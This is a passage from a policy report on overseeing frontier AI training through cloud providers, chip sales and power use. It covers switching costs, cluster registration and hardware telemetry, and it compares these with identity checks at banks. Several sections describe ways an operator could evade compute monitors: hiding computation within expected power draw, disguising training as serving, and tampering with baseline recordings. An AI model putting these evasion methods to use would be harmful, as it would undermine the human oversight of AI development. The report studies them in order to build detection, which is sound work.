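A developer can stop a training run, save its state and continue on other machines. The saved state includes the weights and the running averages that the training program uses to decide how much to change each weight. For a model with a trillion weights, it takes up roughly 16 terabytes. Sending that to another cloud costs about $800 at the 5 cents per gigabyte assumed earlier, compared with $500,000 for 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of training data.

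Five cents per gigabyte is a realistic price for large transfers. Amazon's 2025 list prices for moving data out of its US data centres started at 9 cents per gigabyte and fell to 5 cents for anything above 150 terabytes a month. At those rates, transferring the saved state would cost about $1,400 and the training data about $504,000. A large customer may get a discount, and Amazon and Microsoft now waive the fee for many customers who are switching providers. The transfer would also be quick, taking about 20 minutes for the saved state and about nine days for the training data over a connection of 100 gigabits per second.

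The table compares these sums with two other costs of moving a $100 million run. The estimate for the cost of delay assumes that 20,000 chips, rented at $2 an hour each, stand idle for two weeks while engineers get the software working on the new cluster.

| Cost | Amount | Compared with a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a 16-terabyte saved state | $800 | 0.0008% |
| Sending 10 petabytes of data | $500,000 | 0.5% |
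| Two weeks' delay | $13 million | 13% |
| One unused year of Anthropic's minimum at Amazon | $11 billion | 110 times as much |

Anthropic would incur the last cost, which is 22,000 times the cost of moving the data, only if it took all its work away from Amazon for a year. A small developer that switched with $20 million left on a spending commitment would owe 40 times the data fee. Regulators who want to make switching easier for AI developers would achieve more by looking at unused commitments than at data fees, although the CMA found that these commitments do not harm competition in the wider cloud market.

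The delay could be much shorter than two weeks if the new cloud has the same chips and a similar network. It could be much longer if the chips differ, because software written for one type of chip may run slowly on another or not at all.

### Chips, shares and shortages

Software written for one type of chip ties a developer to that chip, but it ties the developer to a cloud only if no other cloud has the chip. OpenAI has mostly used Nvidia chips, which every large cloud rents out. But Epoch estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, measured by power, with a range of 35% to 70%. Most of these chips were probably at one Amazon campus in Indiana, and Anthropic could not have rented so many anywhere else.

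Anthropic now trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD to avoid depending on one supplier. It says the software for this took years of heavy investment. The analyst Patrick Moorhead thinks switching chips is still difficult, especially for training, and possible only for the largest AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书披露多芯片策略，分析师称或削弱英伟达定价权* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider article. The developers with the largest training runs are therefore probably also the least locked in by software.

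Suppliers also own parts of their customers. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and promised up to $20 billion more, depending partly on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon bought $5 billion and will provide up to another $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon. If Anthropic moved its work elsewhere, it might therefore lose financing as well as the money it had already promised its suppliers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chip company Broadcom has offered up to $42 billion, at 9% interest, to cover Anthropic's rent for chips.

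These investors have little formal say over Anthropic. Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each company can waive its own cap. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. But a supplier that owns shares in a customer can still lose money by reporting it. If an official investigation reduced Anthropic's value by $50 billion, a shareholder with 12% would lose $6 billion.

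Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is larger, at about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. That is above the roughly 20% stake at which reporting a suspicious run stopped being profitable in the earlier hypothetical example.

The suppliers also compete with the developers. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers could "gain insight" into its business and use it in their own plans, and that they might put their own computing needs first. The first concern, that secrets will leak, also makes oversight a heavier burden for developers.

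The chip shortage that the CMA described continued in 2026, and Epoch reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% early that year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, which turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. A developer is unlikely to give up a good cluster when replacing it is so expensive.

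But the same shortage makes developers add suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have at least five, so an authority has to combine more records to see everything they do. Some of these suppliers are smaller AI clouds, which may have weaker identity checks than the hyperscalers.

The chip shortage could also end. An OECD summary lists excess demand among the industry's common features, along with few suppliers and growing cross-ownership, but chip rental prices could collapse if supply overtook demand. Bernstein expects that this would most hurt specialised clouds with expensive loans, which have the most reason to overlook a suspicious customer. Anthropic would still have to pay under its long contracts, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, even though its own customers can leave at any time.

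### Buying a cluster instead

A developer can also leave its suppliers by buying chips and running them itself, in an on-premise cluster. In 2024 Google ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each. The table uses that price, although a small buyer would probably pay more. Buildings, networks and power equipment cost extra.

The table assumes that each chip peaks at 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second (about 2.5 times an H100 at the precision commonly used for training) and runs at 40% of that speed. Epoch estimates that each chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts of power, including the servers and network but not the cooling. The last two columns show the time to reach the EU's threshold and California's higher one.

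| GB200 chips | Price of the chips | Power | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $37.5 million | 2.1 megawatts | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | $375 million | 21 megawatts | 12 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | $3.75 billion | 209 megawatts | 1.2 days | 12 days |

Renting chips is much cheaper than buying them for a single run. At $3.30 per chip-hour, the price large customers paid on long contracts in August 2025, renting 10,000 chips for 116 days costs about $92 million. Buying them costs four times as much, not counting a building or electricity. Buying just to escape a $4 million burden would make little sense. But a developer that expects to use the chips for several years has a good reason to buy them anyway, and it escapes the supplier's checks as a side effect.

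How long it takes to bring new chips into use depends mostly on whether there is already a building with enough power. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to get delivered hardware working for customers, and by late that year this had fallen to weeks. A new data centre usually takes a year or more, and the grid connection can take longer. xAI was unusually fast. It says it had the first 100,000 chips of Colossus 1 running in 122 days, in an empty factory in Memphis. Anyone ordering scarce chips also has to wait for delivery.

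### Why large clusters are easy to see

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large cluster needs a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. Satellite images show the substations, the backup generators and the rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Analysts can count the cooling units and estimate how much heat they remove, which gives a rough figure for the building's power use. They can check that figure against building permits and grid applications. Epoch estimates that 1.9 gigawatts would supply 1.5 million American homes. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GB200s uses as much electricity as 165,000 homes.

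SpaceXAI's row in the table of developers shows how well this can work. Most of the company's chips were at two sites in Memphis, and Epoch estimated its capacity from data on those sites rather than from Nvidia's sales. The estimated range, 551,000 to 700,000, is the narrowest of the five developers.

A cluster of 1,000 GB200s uses about as much electricity as 1,700 homes, a normal amount for a factory or a large hospital. It would fit on one floor of an existing data centre and share power and cooling with other tenants, with no change to the outside of the building. Yet it could pass the EU's threshold in less than four months. A cluster of 10,000 would draw 21 megawatts, which the power company would certainly notice, but on a satellite image it could look like any other medium-sized data centre. Epoch's map of large AI data centres still covers only a minority of the world's AI compute.

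Satellite images also don't show what a visible cluster is being used for. Epoch estimates that Google owns between 4.3 and 5.9 million H100-equivalents, so the high estimate is about 1.4 times the low one. For the share that DeepMind uses, the high estimate is 2.5 times the low one. An outsider can therefore measure Google's data centres fairly well and still have little idea how much of their capacity is training the next Gemini.

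### Controls that still reach an owner

A developer that owns its chips doesn't have a cloud provider, but it still has to get the chips from someone. Only a few companies design the most powerful chips, so an authority could require them to report each large sale, including the buyer, the number of chips and their destination. These records would be most useful for small clusters. The seller's books would clearly show a $37.5 million order for 1,000 GB200s, even if the chips were later kept in a rented room where they were hard to find.

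The records would have gaps. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so its own records may not show which company ends up with them. The duty would have to apply to each later sale as well. Smuggling would leave another gap. Epoch cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite the export controls, though the number is very uncertain. If all of them were H100s, that would be enough for 40 clusters as powerful as the smallest one in the table. Google doesn't buy its TPUs, which provide about three quarters of its compute, as finished chips the way Nvidia's customers do, so those records would have to come from Broadcom and the other companies that help make them.

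Cluster registration would revive a requirement in President Biden's revoked executive order that companies report the location and computing power of large clusters. The order's limit was 10^20 operations per second, which equals 40,000 GB200s by the measure used in the table and would cost $1.5 billion. A company with 39,000 could have stayed off the register and still reached 10^26 operations in 30 days. The limit would have to be about a quarter as high to include every cluster that could reach that total within four months. To include every cluster that could reach the EU's threshold in the same time, it would have to be one-fortieth of the order's limit, and many universities and ordinary companies would then have to register.

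Owners could fail to register their chips, but the authority could compare the register with sales records. A company that had bought 12,000 chips and registered none would have to say where they were. It might have a good answer, such as having spread them over 20 offices or resold them, and the authority could check that too.

To find out what a registered cluster is used for, the authority would need inspectors, as Heim and colleagues suggest, or reliable internal records. Inspectors can check the number of chips against the register, read the electricity meter and ask for recent job logs. Unlike a cloud provider's invoices, these logs belong to the company under inspection, which could have altered them. Inspectors would also need a legal right to enter and enough technical knowledge to recognise a misleading answer.

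Other companies often hold useful records about an owner's cluster. Outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centres and will own part of Hyperion, a large data centre that Meta is building. Lenders sometimes take chips or data centres as security for a loan, and a careful lender will want to know that they exist and still work. The power company bills for the electricity the cluster uses, unless the owner generates its own. None of these companies would normally know which model the owner was training, but their combined records could make it hard to hide a cluster of 10,000 chips. If the owner bought only 1,000 chips, paid in cash and put them in its own building, the sales record might be the only one.

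## What a provider can observe about a training run

A developer that rents its chips leaves better evidence than one that owns them, because another company keeps the logs. The provider can use those logs to calculate a firm upper bound on how much compute a customer has used. Recent experiments suggest that it can usually tell whether a chip is training a model or serving one to users. It generally can't see what data the model learned from or how the model performed in safety tests. Its logs cover only its own machines, so they are complete only for a developer that trains nowhere else.

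### From an invoice to a number of operations

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, an older AI chip, for 90 days. The provider bills for 21.6 million chip-hours, or about 7.8 × 10^10 chip-seconds. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives an A100's maximum speed as 312 trillion operations per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. The cluster can therefore have performed at most 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

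No real job reaches this maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The table shows the totals at different shares of peak speed for the A100s and for the 10,000 newer chips in the earlier example, which each peak at 10^15 operations per second.

| Share of peak speed | 10,000 A100s, 90 days | 10,000 newer chips, 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
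| 40% | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 100% | 2.4 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |

Neither cluster could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations even at full speed, so the provider can rule that out from the invoice. The newer chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations at only 13% of their peak speed, so the provider can be almost certain from the invoice that they passed it. The A100s would pass the EU's threshold at 42% of peak speed but not at 41%, so the provider can't tell from the invoice whether they did.

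In such cases the provider needs measurements from the machines. The most convenient one, Nvidia's standard utilisation figure, can mislead because it measures how much of the time a chip was doing anything, so it can read 100% while the chip does arithmetic at 40% of its peak. More detailed counters exist, but some slow the job too much for constant use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that one profiling tool adds at least 1,200% to a job's running time. The provider also has to know the number format, because an A100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

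Electricity use is a poor substitute for these counters. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on A100s and built a work schedule that hid extra computation equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity without using more energy than expected. In theory the hidden share could reach 116%, because the secret work could use a faster format than the declared work. The hidden share fell to about 6% only when the inspector had several other advantages, such as the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions.

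The developer can also calculate the total from the model's architecture. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe both this method and a hardware-based one. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) explains that training a language model of the usual design takes about six operations per weight for each token. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need 9 × 10^24 operations. If the provider's estimate was 9.7 × 10^24, restarts and small experiments could easily explain the gap. If the developer had declared only 4 × 10^24, an authority would want to know how the rest of the computation was used.

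The two figures won't always match, even if everyone is honest. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the EU, notes that complex architectures make training compute harder to estimate. The Commission also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A developer may do that work elsewhere. The provider's total includes failed experiments and any time the chips spent serving users. That total is an upper limit for any single run on those machines, and it could come from one large model or ten small ones.

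### Telling training from serving

During training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle, often about once a second, and exchange little data with the outside world. When a company serves a finished model, requests arrive irregularly over the internet and the chips work in smaller groups. A provider can see much of this activity from its network equipment and power meters. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers, large and small, and found that they often already collected such data to improve their service.

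The same paper reported that earlier classifiers had identified AI jobs with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Researchers had run most of those jobs themselves, and nobody was trying to hide anything. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no one had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Researchers have since published four such tests.

Rahman and Tajdari's experiment is the closest to what a cloud provider would do. They took nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs. A classifier learned to recognise training from these readings, without access to code or data. Over five rounds, one side invented ways to disguise training and the other retrained the classifier. To simulate an unfamiliar kind of disguise, the researchers tested each family of disguises on a classifier that had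 seen only the other families.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables. They found that the weight update reveals training because it depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less power. They also tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The hardest to detect mixed a lot of serving with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of weights.

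In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) describes a system that records the operator's declared work and flags anything that looks different, so he didn't have to guess what disguised training looks like. The system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among serving, typically within three seconds.

The fourth test covered a whole data centre, but only in simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rhythm of training in the building's power supply. An operator could blur the rhythm by making some training steps much longer than others. In small training experiments, this increased the compute needed to reach the same model quality by 93% to 267%.

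| Experiment | Hardware | Main result | Hardest case tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia chip models, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected when the evader knew how an earlier classifier worked |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule that looks for the update |
| Kimpson | One H200, with a very small model | At least 99.9% of training detected | 0% detected after some kinds of tampering with the recordings |
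| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | At least 27% detected in five minutes, and at least 87% over a day |

These are good results, but false alarms would be a problem at scale. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which judges 30 seconds at a time, wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. At that rate, a chip doing only other work would be flagged about 88 times a day. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five readings are suspicious, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But 10,000 chips with a separate monitor on each would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour. A provider could ignore most of these by looking only for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run occupies thousands of chips.

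Nobody has published a test on a real cluster of that size. Larger jobs may be easier to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, because the chips had to exchange data. But some ordinary training now resembles the disguises. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights. While the model is writing, its chips do much the same work as when serving users.

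The built-in readings can also be trusted only if the customer can't alter them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the operating system. A customer who rents a bare machine from a smaller cloud and controls all its software might be able to send false readings. Providers may therefore see least about the developers who can leave most easily, unless the providers measure power and network traffic outside the machine.

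### Proving what the provider can't see

A provider can't tell from any of these measurements what a model is learning. The 10,000 A100s in the example would take only 22 hours to pass the revoked executive order's threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Many ordinary customers would pass it too, and the provider couldn't tell which of them were training on DNA sequences.

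The provider cannot tell whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities, or what the results were. It may look at customers' data only with their permission, when the law requires it, or when it needs to do so to keep the machines running. Heim and colleagues consider routine access to code and data unacceptable.

Confidential computing might let a customer prove such facts without revealing its code or data. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip whose contents the machine's owner can't read. Phones use one to protect fingerprint data. The hardware can also produce an attestation, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes as proof that a program is running unmodified on a machine the checker can't inspect.

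To prove a test result, the developer and the authority would first agree on a test program. The developer would load the program and its model into the protected area. The hardware would compute a digital fingerprint of each, run the test, and sign the score and the fingerprints with a secret key. The authority would check the signature and make sure the program's fingerprint matched the agreed test. It would learn that a particular model scored, say, 82%, without seeing the model.

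*Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a working prototype on Amazon's cloud. The prototype ran three standard tests at 21.7 times the cost of running the model on AI chips. Most of the extra cost seems to come from using ordinary processors, since the overhead was only about twofold compared with running the model on ordinary processors too. A developer could afford $21,700 for a test that normally costs $1,000, but not $2.17 billion for a training run that normally costs $100 million. AI chips with their own protected areas, such as Nvidia's H100, should reduce the cost.

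Researchers have done less work on proving facts about training itself. A large run uses thousands of chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from one chip may not give auditors enough information. Heim and colleagues describe a method for verifying which data a developer used, but it requires showing sensitive data to the checker. Ansari ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature techniques.

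A developer could also prove that a small model passed every test and not disclose a larger one. The provider's logs would help the authority detect this. If the declared model accounted for 3 million chip-hours and the developer had paid for 20 million, the authority would know to ask about the other 17 million.

### One record or several

If a developer does all its work with one provider, that provider's logs include every chip-hour from the first experiment to the final run. If the developer splits the work among three providers, each has only part of the record and none can calculate the total. This is probably the most direct way lock-in could help oversight.

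Lock-in doesn't stop a developer from adding other providers while keeping its current one, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done despite their long contracts.

A provider also can't tell from its own logs whether they cover all of a developer's training compute. If the logs show no training run above the threshold, the developer may not have done one, or it may have done half the work elsewhere. The authority can find out only by asking the other providers. Even if a developer used only one of ten providers, the authority would need answers from all ten to confirm it.

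A long relationship would also help a provider that checks customers' work the way Kimpson did, because it would have months of recordings of the customer's normal work. A new provider would have to start again. But the recordings help only if the customer was honest when the provider made them. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm level was enough to hide one type of secret training completely. If a customer hid training from the start, the recordings would include it, and the monitor could fail to flag it.

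### What sharing records would take

Seferis and Fist argue that an authority could detect work split among providers if the providers pooled their records. They give detailed reasons but didn't test the system. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, agree that a run using several providers at once will be hard to detect unless the providers share records.

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, and that these companies all measure jobs comparably and check who their customers are. The companies would then report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using code numbers instead of customers' names.

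The codes would have to match across providers. If Amazon called a developer "A17" and Oracle called it "K3", nobody could add its figures together. A central body could issue one code for each developer and its subsidiaries, but it would need reliable information on who owns whom. The providers would also have to use the same method to convert hours on different chips into operations. If one assumed its chips ran at 30% of peak speed and another assumed 50%, the same job would look two-thirds larger at the second. Reports would also have to be frequent, since a 90-day run could be over before a twice-yearly report arrived.

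The hardest choice may be which customers to include in the reports. If providers reported only those above the legal threshold, the reports would miss work split up to stay below it. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* therefore recommends monitoring smaller customers as well. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer would spend at most about 18 months on a run. In that time, about 530 of the newer chips in the example could reach the EU's threshold at 40% of peak speed. A developer that split the work evenly among five providers would need only about 106 chips at each, so the reports would have to include many customers who will never train a frontier model. For California's threshold, the developer would need about 1,060 chips at each provider, so the reports would include far fewer of these customers.

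Developers have good reasons to object to providers sharing customer data. Providers that compete with a developer could use the number of chips it rents, and when, to work out how large its next model will be and roughly when it will be ready. Replacing customer names with code numbers would do little to hide the largest customers, because few companies rent 50,000 chips and competitors could guess which is which. Regular exchanges of customer data between competitors could also break competition law, and Egan and Heim want the US government to publish guidance on what its antitrust laws allow.

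Heim and colleagues warn that some of the more detailed technical readings could expose details of a customer's data, and other researchers have worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. *Beyond Training* adds that privacy law is a bigger obstacle to monitoring how people use models than to monitoring training runs. A sharing scheme could avoid much of this risk by leaving the detailed readings with each provider and collecting only one total per customer each month.

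Sending those totals to an authority instead of to other providers would also keep them from competitors. But the authority would hold a list of nearly every large AI project on rented chips, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. If the authority were American, other governments might object to having their companies on the list.

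## How identity checks work in practice at banks and smaller clouds

Pooling providers' records helps only if each provider knows who its customers are. No published experiment seems to have tested this at cloud companies, but the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman have tested it at thousands of banks and company-formation agents, which have had a similar duty for years. Many of these firms offered their services without asking who the real customer was. Renting a large cluster anonymously is much harder than buying a company anonymously, but a few thousand chips are enough to pass the EU's threshold, and many small companies now rent out chips.

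### Emails to company-formation agents

A shell company has no real business of its own, but it can own property and hold a bank account. Anyone can set one up online in a few days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, requires that investigators be able to trace each company to its real, or beneficial, owner. The agents who form and sell these companies bear most of the responsibility for checking who owns them.

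*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the results of two experiments in which researchers posed as consultants who wanted a company. They emailed agents to ask what the company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. In 2010 and 2011, they sent 7,146 requests to almost 3,800 agents in more than 170 countries. They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 requests.

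| Agent's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for photo ID without certification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no photo ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Among agents willing to do business, the share that asked for no photo ID rose from about 30% to 40%. To find an agent that asked for none, a customer would have had to approach 11 on average in the first round and 10 in the second. The two groups of agents were different, so the rise may not be real. Still, ID checks did not visibly improve after a decade of new rules on company ownership.

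American agents did especially badly in the first round. Most ignored the emails, but of the 336 willing to sell a company, 274 asked for no photo ID. Agents in tax havens were much stricter. A customer would have had to approach more than 25 agents there to find one that didn't ask for proper ID, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Rich countries had pressed the havens to tighten their rules, which probably explains the difference. A regulator shouldn't assume that a small American cloud checks its customers better than a Malaysian one.

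The researchers also varied the emails at random to see what made agents more careful (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, 2015). Mentioning the international rules had no significant effect, and offering to pay extra made agents less likely to follow them. Signs of a terrorism risk, or a mention of the US tax authority, reduced both offers of anonymous companies and requests for proper identification, because worried agents mostly avoided the customer instead of checking more carefully.

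### Banks and sanctioned customers

Banks have more to lose than formation agents, because regulators watch them closely and have fined some of them billions of dollars. To test them, the researchers legally set up a dozen companies and emailed roughly 5,000 banks around the world to ask for accounts. Some companies came from low-risk countries such as New Zealand. Others came from tax havens, from countries with a reputation for corruption, or from Pakistan, which the researchers chose to signal a risk of terrorist financing. In the emails, they also put the company's recent business at more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

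*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an early draft of the study, reports that banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 requests, or 22.7%. The link to Pakistan and an explicit demand for secrecy both led to more refusals, but the banks that remained willing did not check these customers more strictly. The amount of business made no significant difference. The published version, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), likewise concludes that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk customers.

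The 2022 paper combines banks and agents in its overall second-round results, and its text and table are inconsistent. The text implies that 28% of firms willing to do business failed to ask for proper identification, while the table implies that 43% asked for none. Either failure rate is high for a legal requirement.

In the bank study, about a third of the replies that requested identification didn't specify that it had to be the owner's. A bank could have checked the passport of an employee or a hired director without learning who controlled the company. Cloud providers would have the same problem with a know-your-customer rule, because the person who signs the contract may have no part in deciding to train a model.

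The draft attributes the results to "organizational scripts", fixed routines that staff apply to every customer. Such routines may still work for compute oversight, because counting chip-hours doesn't take the judgment needed to decide whether a consultancy from Bangladesh is suspicious. A rule that requires extra checks above a fixed amount of compute could become part of a routine and run partly on billing software, though staff would still need judgment to find a customer's real owner.

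A third experiment suggests that public attention can matter more than the wording of a law. For *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) sent requests to formation agents and similar firms using the names of Russian officials under sanctions, with only the middle initial changed. Before the invasion of Ukraine, in countries with the relevant sanctions laws, 4.2% of requests in these names produced an offer without proper identification, compared with 4.1% of requests in ordinary names. In May 2022, three months after the invasion, firms were far less likely to answer requests in the sanctioned names, although the law had not changed.

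The change was larger in countries with sanctions laws, so the laws probably helped once people were paying attention. Cloud providers might similarly become careful after a scandal over a dangerous model, but by then the model would already exist.

### What doesn't carry over to chips

A shell company costs less than many laptops to set up, but renting enough chips to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. This assumes that about 3,200 H100s run for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed and rent for $2 per chip-hour. The provider's sales staff, lawyers and engineers will spend weeks dealing with a customer who wants that many scarce chips, and its finance department will want to know whether the customer can pay.

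These contacts make it harder to stay anonymous, but a provider can be confident that a new company will pay in advance and still not know who gave it the money. Providers use commercial credit checks to find customers who won't pay. Under an oversight rule, they would also need to find customers who pay promptly but shouldn't have access to the computing power.

The experiments may also overstate how careless the firms were. An agent that doesn't mention a passport in an email may still ask for one before completing the sale. The many firms that never replied may have been busy, uninterested in foreign customers or screening out suspicious ones. The researchers called some of the banks that hadn't replied, but most didn't answer.

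The finding that banks ignored the size of the customer's business probably doesn't apply to large training runs. In the earlier theoretical example, a provider weighed its profit from a suspicious customer against the penalty for ignoring the warning signs. Banks that follow a script don't seem to make that calculation for an ordinary account. But senior managers negotiate the largest cloud contracts, and they would notice a customer worth $14 million.

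### Where banks' risky customers went

A provider that follows the rules may find it cheaper to turn away a whole group of customers than to investigate each one, a practice known in banking as "de-risking". *Debanked (2024)*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, explains that a bank closes an account if finding out whether the customer is a criminal costs more than the customer is worth, even though most such customers are innocent.

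The think tank reports that UK banks closed 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, about half of them over concerns about financial crime. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated that 80% (±11 percentage points) had closed accounts over money-laundering risks (RegReport, 2018). World Bank surveys found that banks in many countries were dropping money-transfer companies, which migrants use to send wages home (Center for Global Development, *Two World Bank Surveys Provide (Imperfect) Evidence that De-risking Might Be Hurting*, 2015). It is disputed how many of these closures result from the money-laundering rules rather than from ordinary commercial decisions.

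It is harder to find out where the customers went. In *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations*, Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024) found that after Caribbean financial centres tightened their rules, business activity rose in US counties with financial links to those centres, especially among small firms, in industries prone to money laundering and in areas with a lot of drug trafficking. They interpret this as criminals setting up front companies at home after laundering money offshore became harder. They infer this from the pattern of new businesses and did not trace individual criminals, but it is what one would expect when a rule covers only some of the places where people can take their business.

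Strict enforcement can also change which providers survive. Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume found in *The Weight of Compliance* (2026) that tougher enforcement of money-laundering rules in the United States raised costs most for small banks. In the counties most exposed to money laundering, small banks shrank and large ones grew. Total lending in these counties did not fall relative to other counties, so the large banks seem to have replaced the loans that small banks stopped making.

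Identity checks at cloud providers might also push customers towards the largest ones. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, predicted this shortly before President Biden's October 2023 order, and pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI, which supported customer checks, stood to gain. Checking every customer would probably also lead providers to reject some harmless ones, such as a university laboratory in a country that staff consider risky, but most of these customers would avoid the checks if they applied only above a high compute threshold.

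### The smaller AI clouds

The same newsletter argued that customer checks would be easier for clouds than for banks, because the United States had over 4,000 banks but only a few relevant clouds, which it listed as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM and "a few upstarts" such as CoreWeave and Lambda. That list was soon much too short. In November 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 209 companies renting out AI chips, and it had tested the services of 84 of them.

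Most of the newcomers are specialised AI clouds, or "neoclouds". They buy Nvidia chips, often with borrowed money, and rent them out with fewer extra services than Amazon or Microsoft offer. Some used to mine cryptocurrency, so they already had buildings and cheap electricity.

Having fewer cloud providers helps enforcement because a customer needs only one that doesn't check identification. If each provider independently had the 8.6% chance of asking for no identification that the researchers found in their first round of emails, the chance that at least one wouldn't ask would be 36% with five providers, 59% with ten and 99% with fifty. The percentages for real clouds are unknown and are probably lower for expensive clusters.

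The smaller clouds have much less compute than their number suggests. At the end of 2025, hyperscalers and Chinese companies owned about 76% of the world's tracked AI compute. The remaining 24% or so includes SpaceXAI's chips, so the smaller clouds owned less than that. A more exact figure isn't available because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists a significant minority of the world's compute under "Other".

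Much of this capacity is already rented to a few very large customers. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's prospectus, and almost certainly still provided 45% in early 2026. These arrangements leave fewer chips for unknown customers and give the hyperscalers some influence over smaller clouds. Microsoft could make customer checks a condition of its contracts, much as the 2024 Commerce proposal would have required American clouds to do with foreign resellers.

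Nvidia has even more influence. It supplies nearly all the chips that smaller clouds rent out, and it invests in some of these companies. In January 2026 it bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares. It had already agreed to pay, until 2032, for capacity that CoreWeave can't rent to anyone else. An authority could therefore reach many smaller clouds through one supplier, for example by requiring Nvidia to sell large numbers of chips only to companies that check their customers.

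But Nvidia has a commercial reason not to be too strict with smaller clouds. Google and Amazon make chips that compete with Nvidia's, so Nvidia benefits when smaller clouds take business from them. It probably wouldn't refuse to supply a fast-growing customer over poor identity checks unless the law required it to and penalized it for failing to.

### Restricted customers who rented chips

The best-documented cases of customers renting chips they weren't allowed to buy involve Chinese companies. Most of these rentals appear to have been lawful, because they took place before the November 2026 rule on remote access. A rental before the rule could still be illegal if, for instance, the provider knew that the work would support weapons programmes. The cases show that customers turn to renting when they can't buy chips, but they aren't evidence of providers breaking a know-your-customer rule,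 because no such rule applied.

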